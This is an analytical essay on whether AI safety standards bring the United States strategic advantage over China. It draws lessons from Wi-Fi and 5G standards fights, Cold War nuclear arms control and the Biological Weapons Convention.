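Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, makes a case for safety that has little to do with advantage. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) accepts that the American military will seek superiority, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. Superior forces deter attacks but not the accidents that complex new technologies will produce. Other countries soon copy each innovation, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and a virus or an AI system that one of them releases by mistake could harm Americans. Danzig concludes that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their own technology through shared controls, agreed reporting systems, joint emergency plans, norms and treaties.

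If China copied American testing methods, Chinese accidents would become rarer, which Danzig would welcome. Chinese weapons would also work better, which an American general might not welcome. A company that had sold itself as the safe choice would lose that selling point. A standard meant to burden China would burden both countries about equally, and a coalition united by its differences from China would lose one of them.

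Danzig's reason for a standard therefore becomes stronger when the rival adopts it, while most of the other reasons become weaker. The two kinds of reasons often appear together. Brandt and colleagues list standards among the ways to "sharpen America's edge", but they also want more talks with Chinese experts about high-risk uses of AI, and they warn against turning standards bodies into an arena for geopolitics. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed talks with China on testing and using AI weapons, kept separate from wider disputes between the two countries.

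A government can, without contradiction, share some practices and use others to compete. But Beijing has to guess which kind Washington is offering. If an American official wins support at home for a standard by calling it a way to beat China, Chinese officials have a good reason to reject it.

### The standards game

In one situation, both sides gain from a common rule even though each wants a different one. Suppose the two countries need a format for recording what an AI system did before an accident. Each would prefer its own, because its companies already use it, but two formats would be useless to everyone. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

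| | China uses the American format | China uses the Chinese format |
|---|---|---|
| US uses the American format | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| US uses the Chinese format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both use the American format, China gets 2. It would prefer 3, but switching alone would leave it with 0, so it stays. The United States would stay with the Chinese format for the same reason. Neither agreement needs inspectors, because neither country would gain by breaking it alone.

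Agreeing on a common format is hard. If neither side knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each insists on its own format with probability 3/5. China then expects 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from choosing the American format and 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from choosing its own, so it has no reason to change, and the same is true of the United States. They end up with different formats with probability 13/25, and each expects less than the 2 it would get from an agreement on the other's format.

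Moving first helps. If American companies adopt the American format and cannot easily undo it, China's best reply is to adopt it too. Axios found both governments doing something like this in 2019, taking positions early so that the eventual compromise would be closer to their own. The two countries could also combine parts of both formats, which might be worth 2.5 to each.

When the US and China compete over standards, both want an agreement but disagree about its contents. This differs from a race, which can be a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by breaking an agreement, or a trust dilemma, where each side races only out of fear.

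AI safety has elements of all three. Agreeing on definitions, test formats and reporting forms resembles the standards game, but agreeing on how long to delay a powerful model does not, because the side that skips the delay gains time. A government that confuses the two kinds of problem can do harm. According to a 2019 article in Foreign Affairs, the main danger of an AI arms race is that believing in one could lead every country to deploy unsafe systems.

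The example also assumes that both countries get zero if they adopt different standards. But a country with a huge home market may do well with its own standard, and a country that fears its rival's technology may see some benefit in being incompatible. If going alone were worth 2.5 to China, it would reject the American format unless it received a better offer.

### WAPI: a security standard that others refused

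Wireless networking offers a test of whether security standards can bring strategic advantage. The encryption in early Wi-Fi was weak, and researchers had broken it by 2001. In May 2003 China issued its own security standard, WAPI, and made it compulsory for Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country from December, with a transition period until June 2004. The encryption algorithm was secret, and foreign manufacturers could get it only by working with one of about two dozen Chinese companies, some of them competitors. They feared that doing so would force them to reveal their own designs.

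The security problem was real, but fixing it did not require foreign companies to go through Chinese ones. Intel announced in March 2004 that it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China rather than comply. Three cabinet-level American officials wrote to Beijing to object. In April, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. Two months later, the international engineering body behind Wi-Fi finished its own fix, a standard called 802.11i.

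China then tried to make WAPI an international standard, but national standards bodies rejected it in 2006 and approved 802.11i instead. From 2009, Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Manufacturers added WAPI for the Chinese market, but most people kept using ordinary Wi-Fi security.

China had tried to set a standard first and make everyone else adopt it. It failed because chipmakers could sell elsewhere and Chinese computer makers needed foreign chips. China's home market was smaller then, so the same tactic might work better today.

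### 5G: one standard, two groups of suppliers

For third-generation mobile phones, China promoted its own standard, TD-SCDMA, which hardly anyone used abroad. By the time of 5G, Chinese companies were strong enough to do well within a common standard. Engineers wrote that standard in 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, China and India. CSIS's *The United States Needs a National Standards Strategy* explains that companies contribute their technology to such bodies because worldwide adoption repays the research.

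They still fought over the contents. In 2016 Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, wanted to correct transmission errors with polar codes, while Qualcomm backed a method called LDPC. The engineers chose LDPC for data channels and polar codes for control channels, a compromise like the 2.5 in the example. The pressure to vote as a bloc evidently does not always work. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, had supported LDPC in an early vote. When this became widely known in China in 2018, many people called the company unpatriotic, and its founder had to defend it in public.

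The 5G technical standard did not split, but countries competed over who would build the networks. In 2018 Australia excluded suppliers that a foreign government could secretly direct. The following year, officials from about 30 countries met in Prague and recommended that governments consider the legal system of a supplier's home country as well as its equipment. These criteria counted against Huawei because a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. The United States also restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019.

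From 2010, Britain tried inspecting Huawei's products at a centre that the company paid for and British intelligence oversaw. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that it could offer only limited assurance. Inspectors had struggled to confirm that the source code they read was the code running in the equipment. They had also found serious defects, which British officials put down to poor engineering rather than sabotage by Beijing. In January 2020 Britain nevertheless let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. Washington then tightened its chip restrictions, and British experts warned that Huawei would have to switch to components they could not properly assess. In July Britain told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

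Huawei's share of world telecoms equipment revenue hardly changed, going from a little under 30% in 2018 to about 30% in 2023, according to the research firm Dell'Oro. It lost business in countries that excluded it but gained from China's enormous 5G building programme. European suppliers lost business in turn. After Sweden banned Huawei in 2020, the share of a large Chinese 5G order going to the Swedish company Ericsson fell from about 11% to about 2%. Huawei's total revenue fell by nearly 30% in 2021, but mainly because the American chip restrictions had crippled its phone business.

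Huawei's patents remained part of the 5G standard despite the split among suppliers. In 2021 the company announced royalties of up to $2.50 per phone, including phones sold in countries that had banned its network equipment.

For a while, the restrictions hurt American influence over standards. Lawyers worried that discussing technology in a committee that included Huawei might count as an illegal export, so some American engineers stopped taking part. BIS corrected this in June 2020 with a rule that allowed companies to share technology with Huawei to develop standards.

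### The four questions

Both countries gained more from keeping the common 5G standard than from leaving it, because it gave their companies a world market and a share of the royalties. China had no such incentive to accept the security criteria, because Huawei could never satisfy them. Huawei could fix its software, and in 2018 it promised to spend $2 billion on doing so, but it could not change Chinese law. WAPI had a similar fault, since foreign companies could comply only by depending on their competitors.

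Each side could easily check whether the other followed the technical standard, because a phone that doesn't follow it won't connect. Security was much harder to check, even with ten years of access to Huawei's code. Compliance with an AI safety agreement would probably be closer to security in this respect. Anyone can check whether a developer has filled in the agreed form, but it takes far more work to find out whether the form describes the model the developer is running.

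Behaviour changed less than the headlines suggested, but Britain, Sweden and Australia would probably have bought more from Huawei without the criteria, since the company was competitive on price and quality. It is harder to judge whether the common standard changed behaviour, because operators and phone makers wanted worldwide compatibility anyway, and the two governments did not have to restrain themselves to provide it.

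The United States and China kept cooperating on a shared standard for radio signals while their rivalry shifted to suppliers and then to chips, and accelerated. The standard remained useful, since phones still work in both countries. But American chip restrictions helped end Britain's inspection arrangement, which had been a way to build trust in another part of the rivalry.

This evidence gives mixed support to the argument that safety and ethics standards bring strategic advantage. Security concerns won Ericsson and Nokia customers in allied countries, and allies acted together, though slowly and under American pressure. Huawei earned money even from hostile markets because it had written part of the standard. But strict criteria did not shrink Huawei's share of the world market.

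### Does talk of catastrophe help China?

Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025) objects to one version of the argument, calling the American emphasis on catastrophic risk "counterproductive". Many developing countries care more about growth than about hypothetical superintelligence. They also remember how nuclear rules divided the world into haves and have-nots, and fear that AI safety rules could hold them back in the same way. China encourages that fear while offering a more hopeful vision, and now has its own AI cooperation organisation. The American emphasis would make the world less safe if it led those countries to choose Chinese systems, because they would also import what Drexel considers a deficient safety culture.

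Drexel rates the prospects of US-China cooperation as low for rules of war and genetics, negligible for state use of AI, and medium-low for catastrophic risks. Drexel argues that near-equality between the two countries would be dangerous because an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom, and therefore recommends that the United States seek decisive superiority, talk less about risk, and pursue its safety diplomacy more discreetly.

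The point about audiences seems right, since a minister in a poor country has little reason to welcome a rule that raises the price of AI and mainly protects others. But this is a reason to change the offer, for example by paying for the tests or sharing the tools. Atoms for Peace was an offer of that sort. The objection does not show that the risks are small or that two countries with frontier models should stop discussing them.

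The case for superiority is weaker. Danzig responds that a lead does not prevent accidents and may cause more of them. A three-month lead is also far from decisive, and in 2026 Drexel wrote that the competition was too close for either country to pull far ahead. Drexel still calls for vigorous competition, but has more faith in clever diplomacy than in dominance, and criticises Washington for neglecting "politically feasible" controls.

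### The charge that safety is a pretext

Chinese officials often say that American rules are about power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that at the United Nations in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs".

The suspicion has some basis in history. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that researchers concerned with AI safety popularized the idea that computing power is a chokepoint. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, NSCAI called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and several people behind the 2022 chip controls had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the research centre that published Hwang's paper. Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed the safety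 rules of November 2026, also argues in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Some people who want to make AI safe also want to keep China behind, and from Beijing the two groups can look the same.

Someone can sincerely fear an engineered plague and also want to win, so a strategic motive does not show that the danger is invented. It is more useful to ask whether the rule's author would accept the same rule, and whether the other side could satisfy it by behaving well. The chip controls meet neither condition, and Washington barely claims otherwise. WAPI would also have failed, although it addressed a real flaw. A rule would meet both conditions if it required every frontier developer to run the same tests for help with biological weapons and opened the results to both governments. American tests of Chinese models would look less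 like an effort to promote American products if Chinese testers could examine American models on the same terms.

### Would dropping the rules work better?

In Washington, the most influential objection to safety standards is that they slow the United States down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". The argument holds only if a lead will last, rules seriously slow innovation, and the faster country ends up more secure.

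Abiri disputes all three. Leads vanish quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models, for example, fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Good rules can help companies by making their legal obligations clear. And unregulated AI would expose every country to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to wider access to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. Abiri says Beijing makes a similar trade-off. In 2023 it dropped a draft requirement that developers of generative AI obtain a licence in advance, but kept its political censorship and security assessments.

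The claim about innovation needs more care because much of the research on it concerns environmental rules. One review that Abiri cites finds that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That is decent evidence about disclosure requirements or routine tests, but it is of little use for judging a compulsory wait like the one Amodei proposes. Even a short lead could matter if AI speeds up AI research.

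Abiri's argument about leads also weakens the case for safety standards as a source of strategic advantage. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, they can probably copy a published safety test even sooner, so any advantage from the test itself would be brief. Alliances and a reputation for honesty are advantages that take longer to build, and a government risks both when it treats safety as a slogan.

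## Nuclear weapons: limits, loopholes and shared safety technology

The United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons against each other for more than forty years and negotiated about them for most of that time. They considered many of the arrangements that people now propose for AI. A plan for international control of the technology failed. Both countries roughly kept to a test ban and a cap on missile launchers, but these agreements left them free to compete in other ways. The United States also told the Soviet Union how to keep nuclear weapons locked, but later declined to tell China.

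### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not be enough to prevent an arms race. It proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous nuclear work itself. Any country that ran its own plant for such work would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that nobody would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this the most detailed American plan of the period.

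President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it, largely because conservatives in Congress found him acceptable. The original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch made the plan tougher, calling for swift penalties and no Security Council veto in atomic matters. The agency would begin by surveying uranium supplies, including those in the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control had been "put into effective operation", as Baruch said in his speech of June 14, 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

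Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch's survey would have made it reveal at least one of these before the United States gave up anything, and Washington could then have withdrawn. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

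American officials feared losing their deterrent while U.S. troops were going home and Soviet troops remained in Europe, according to the Energy Department history published by OSTI. Stalin opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have told the Americans enough without appearing to the Soviets to threaten their survival. This is an extreme case of the transparency-security trade-off. The dispute over the veto got more attention but probably mattered less, because the only real penalty for a great power was war.

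Soviet documents suggest that Moscow was not negotiating in earnest. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Foreign Minister Molotov told Stalin in November 1946 that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for lacking any international control. Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years afterwards that Stalin would certainly not have given it up.

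In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Moscow could veto the proposals in the Security Council, so they had effectively failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Washington had also overestimated how long it would stay ahead, which gave it little reason to negotiate away its lead. Two of its senior science officials had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to do so.

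Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They list other things that might have, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or a rough balance of power between the two countries. Later history supports the second. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other.

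### The 1963 test ban

In the 1950s nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and public opposition grew. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to agree on a ban on all tests, but the instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviets were offering two or three. *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (Office of the Historian, 1963) records that in June the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, concluded that a full ban without adequate on-site verification would endanger national security.

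On July 2 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to leave underground tests out of the ban. The Arms Control Association explains that this avoided the dispute over inspections. An explosion in the air scatters debris that aircraft can collect far outside the country responsible, so no country had to let inspectors in. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15, and the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty three weeks later.

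Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, gives yearly counts that show what happened next.

| Year | US, above ground or underwater | US, underground | Soviet, above ground or underwater | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
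| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

After 1963, neither country tested above ground again, but together they carried out 1,177 underground explosions, about two thirds of all the nuclear explosions in their history. The treaty seems to have changed Soviet behaviour more, because the Americans were already doing much of their testing underground, while the Soviets had done so only twice. Neither country tested in 1959 or 1960, during an informal pause, but the Soviet Union ended the pause in 1961 with its largest series of tests up to then. So although both might eventually have stopped testing in the air without a treaty, we can't assume they would have.

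This substitution was part of the bargain in Washington. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions, including an aggressive programme of permitted tests and the upkeep of the weapons laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. A Department of Defense history shows that they were still insisting on such a programme in 1977. The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* describes how the United States set off a device of nearly five megatons under an Alaskan island in 1971 to test a warhead for its missile defences. The Archive also argues that the treaty made it easier to develop weapons, because underground tests became routine.

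The treaty did reduce fallout. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says it may also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China refused to sign and carried out another 69 tests above ground, the last in China in 1980.

The ban also survived small breaches. It prohibited underground tests that spread debris beyond the testing country's borders, and some tests leaked. An American test in December 1970 produced a cloud 8,000 feet high. State Department officials believed that the Soviets had committed "technical violations". The two governments kept such complaints out of public view under what the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes as a gentlemen's agreement.

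Nuclear testing continued underground partly because a full ban was hard to verify, but also because the military wanted to keep testing. A 1973 U.S. Senate resolution calling for talks on a full ban already noted significant progress in detecting underground tests, yet negotiators did not complete a treaty until 1996, after the Cold War. The treaty has never entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

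### SALT and the ABM Treaty, 1972

By the end of the 1960s each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other. Missile defences threatened this balance. A country with good defences might hope to strike first and shoot down whatever missiles its rival had left to fire back, so the rival would build more of them.

In Moscow in May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended areas with 100 interceptors apiece, a limit they cut to one area each in 1974. The other agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep about 1,050 on land and have up to 710 on submarines, while the Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 on land and have up to 950 on submarines. The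 Soviet Union could have more launchers, but the agreement did not cover bombers, of which the United States had far more.

The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them, so no inspector had to enter either country. A silo, for example, is a large hole in the ground that takes many months to build. Both sides promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the agreements covered.

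Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried. In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads, each able to hit a different target. That year it also proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with inspections on Soviet soil, but Moscow rejected the proposal. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which would have let them catch up with the technology. The Americans also could not have checked whether Soviet factories were making the warheads. The 1972 agreement therefore left multiple warheads unrestricted.

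The United States put a missile with three warheads into 550 of its silos, which gave it 1,650 warheads without adding launchers. It also fitted 496 submarine tubes with a missile that usually carried about ten warheads. The Pentagon estimated that US long-range forces had about 5,700 warheads and bombs in 1972 and 9,200 at the start of 1979. The Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to 5,000. By 1990 each country had more than 10,000.

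Missiles with multiple warheads also made a crisis more dangerous. Suppose it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses two missiles to destroy one and ends up worse off. If every missile carries ten, a single missile can destroy five, which carry 50 warheads. Each side then has a reason to fire first, and to fear that the other will. Submarines, which were much harder to find, reduced the danger but did not remove it. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads.

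The cap on launchers did have some value. The Soviet Union had gone from about 300 land-based long-range missiles in 1966 to about 1,500 in 1972. Until the agreement, American planners did not know where the buildup would stop, although construction had already begun to slow. The United States gave up little by accepting the cap, since it had not planned to build more silos.

The ABM Treaty probably achieved more. Without it, each side would have had to build enough missiles to overcome the defences it imagined the other might have in ten years. The Soviet Union kept a system around Moscow, and the United States closed its only site in 1976, after a few months of full operation. Defences were expensive and did not work well, so the two countries might not have built many even without the treaty. But the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, and in 2018 President Putin presented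 several new Russian weapons as a response to American missile defences.

The 1972 agreements also set up a commission where the two governments could discuss suspected violations, and committed them to further talks. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concedes that SALT failed to cut existing arsenals but credits it with preparing the way for treaties that did. The 1991 START treaty counted warheads as well as launchers and let inspectors examine missiles up close. The Cold War was ending by then, so SALT only partly explains this progress.

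### Locks for an enemy's weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. A PAL protects against a thief, a rogue officer or an ally who seizes the weapon, but not against a president who orders an attack because of a false alarm.

President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, after members of Congress had found some of the weapons on allied aircraft with very little protection. His officials wanted Soviet weapons to be equally secure, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke publicly about the American precautions, partly so that the Soviets would hear. The Americans shared the general idea but kept the designs secret.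 The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is unclear how much the American hints helped.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why such help only sometimes succeeds. He compares American cooperation with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to the attempts to cooperate with China. According to Hatz, the outcome depends on the complexity of the technology and on trust. A country can share a simple safety measure by describing it, but a complex one requires experts from both sides to work closely together, and each side may expose secrets about its weapons.

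The early PALs were simple enough to describe in a speech, which helps explain why the United States could share the idea with its main enemy two months after the Cuban missile crisis. By the 1990s, designers were building far more sophisticated locks deep into the warhead. Explaining how to fit one could reveal how the US warhead worked, and the recipient would have to reveal something about its own. When Chinese experts showed interest in PALs that decade, the Clinton administration decided not to share them, although relations with China were much better than relations with Moscow had been in 1962.

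In the 1990s, by contrast, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together for years to protect Russia's nuclear materials from theft. This work was also complex, but the scientists had come to know and trust one another. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, was one of the collaboration's main organizers.

The Americans tried something similar with China. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear science and safety and was eager to learn, and that the Americans were keen to resume a collaboration the 1949 revolution had interrupted. In the mid-1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories began an exchange on guarding and accounting for nuclear materials, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. The following year a congressional committee reported that China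 had stolen American warhead designs. Experts disputed how much the alleged theft had helped China, but the exchange ended.

Cooperation later resumed on less sensitive matters. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. In July 2026 NTI held unofficial talks at the centre with two Chinese organizations.

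Ding's explanation fits these cases well, but there are only a few of them, and the two causes are hard to separate. The 1999 scandal would probably have stopped even an exchange about much simpler equipment. Recipients can be suspicious too. After 2001 the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, while some Pakistanis feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

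RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL story to AI. It argues that the United States may again have an interest in making a competitor safer, and that contacts between experts now could make this possible later. But technical help with safety could also make Chinese AI more capable, so RAND suggests it may be better to discuss topics such as incident reporting and risk management procedures.

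### The four questions

The Baruch Plan failed the first question because it did not offer both sides a gain at every stage. The test ban met that condition, since both governments escaped public anger over fallout and could keep improving their weapons, while newcomers faced higher costs. In 1972 each side had enough missiles to destroy the other, so extra launchers were worth little. The United States did not need a bargain to share its advice about locks, because it would be safer if the Soviets took the advice, whatever they did in return.

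The successful limits covered things each side could detect from outside the other's territory, such as radioactive debris in the air and missile silos in the ground. Neither side could reliably detect small underground explosions or count the warheads on a missile this way. Limiting what could be detected from outside made the agreements possible, but it also left loopholes for what could not.

The clearest change in behaviour is that the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground. The launcher cap and the ABM Treaty probably changed some plans, although cost would have restrained both countries anyway. It is harder to show that the American advice led the Soviet Union to put locks on its weapons, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of them.

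The rivalry mostly moved elsewhere. Critics of arms control say the treaties redirected the competition without restraining it, and the numbers of underground tests and warheads support this view. Defenders reply that the treaties made the competition more predictable and less dangerous. They can point to the American overestimates of Soviet missile numbers that drove the missile race around 1960. After 1972, each side knew how many launchers it faced. Other agreements of the period, such as the Moscow-Washington hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, also reduced the risk of misunderstanding.

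Each view is right about some of the treaties. Moving tests underground left the arms race about as dangerous as before, but it was worth accepting because it spared people a good deal of radiation. Putting more warheads on each missile instead of building more missiles was worse, because it rewarded a first strike. Predictability about launchers didn't bring much calm either. By the late 1970s many American strategists feared that Soviet multiple warheads could destroy their land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The ABM Treaty is the best evidence for the defenders, since it limited missile defenses, which would have given both sides a reason to build more offensive weapons.

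### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many writers object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a nuclear policy would not work for AI, because finding out why it would fail is also a lesson.

Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, whereas private companies lead in AI. Truman and Stalin could have stopped their own bomb programmes with an order. A president who signed an AI agreement today would also have to make several competing companies comply, and some of them give their models away.

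The second difference is that model weights are easy to copy, and once they are public, no agency can take them back. Uranium is scarce and heavy, and turning it into a bomb takes large plants, which is why Acheson and Lilienthal thought one agency could own all of it. Advanced chips are more like uranium, so many proposals for controlling AI focus on them.

Chips are easier to count than AI capability is to measure, much as launchers were easier to count than warheads. If the United States and China capped the number of chips used to train a model, developers could still improve their models without breaking the cap, by finding more efficient training methods or letting finished models work on each problem for longer. Negotiators could revise the cap as methods changed, but they would need to know about the new methods, which companies treat as trade secrets.

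According to Zaidi and Dafoe, another difference is that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI has no obvious equivalent threshold. If a better model is always worth having, a freeze like the one in 1972 will be much harder to agree on.

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons favour cooperation on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their interests conflict less. Relations between the United States and China have since worsened. Still, American testers can download a Chinese model and examine it within hours of its release, whereas the Soviet bomb surprised American intelligence in 1949.

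## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited their 1972 nuclear agreements to promises that each could check by satellite. They also signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that April, with Britain and others, and agreed to give up an entire class of weapons without any inspections. The United States had already ended its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union secretly built the largest one in history.

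### What the treaty forbids

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also give up any weapons or equipment for spreading them. The U.S. Department of State has published the full text and a history of the talks.

Whether work is banned depends on its purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the same fermenters can be used for either. Smithson (2025) points out in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that a germ weapons plant has few features that a satellite could pick out and is hard to recognise even from the inside. A country that suspects a violation can consult the other government or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

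Britain's original draft also prohibited research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors. The United States had little reason to insist on them, because President Nixon had already renounced biological warfare unconditionally in November 1969. The country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its officials doubted that biological weapons had much military use. According to The New York Review of Books, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also told Henry Kissinger that an American programme would develop techniques for others to copy. A treaty without inspections would require the Americans to give up almost nothing and might restrain other countries.

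France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December 1971, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. China had stayed out of the negotiations and called the result a "sham", in part because it left out chemical weapons. China joined the treaty in 1984.

### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that commanders considered closing it, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Then Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons. A secret decree launched a new programme in 1971, and another in 1973 founded Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian organisation making drugs and vaccines.

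At its height the programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites, by Smithson's count. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the defence ministry and 10,000 on diseases of crops and livestock. Scientists bred strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. Seven or eight plants were on standby to make thousands of tons of germs within a year if war seemed likely, so the Soviet Union did not need to store all of its wartime supply.

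In April 1979 workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter, and the next shift started the machinery without a new one. Anthrax spores drifted over the city and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts quickly rejected that explanation, according to the National Security Archive, but they could not visit the plant to prove their own. In 1988 the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* still called the evidence behind this and other American charges "largely discredited". Meselson, who had found the Soviet account plausible, led a team that visited the city in the 1990s and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

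Contacts between scientists did not expose the programme either. In October 1989 an American delegation discussed the control of biological weapons with Soviet colleagues at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). A later director of the institute said it had been one of the main bodies carrying out the secret decrees, though he described the work as "biosecurity".

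Later that month Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. Soviet papers that Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show officials preparing the reply that Foreign Minister Shevardnadze gave the Americans that August: "We have no biological weapons." By Leitenberg's count, Western leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow to stop as many as fifteen times. President Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it.

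President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia agreed that September to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but it never let them in. The talks ended in 1996, and under Vladimir Putin the government went back to saying that all the Soviet work had been defensive.

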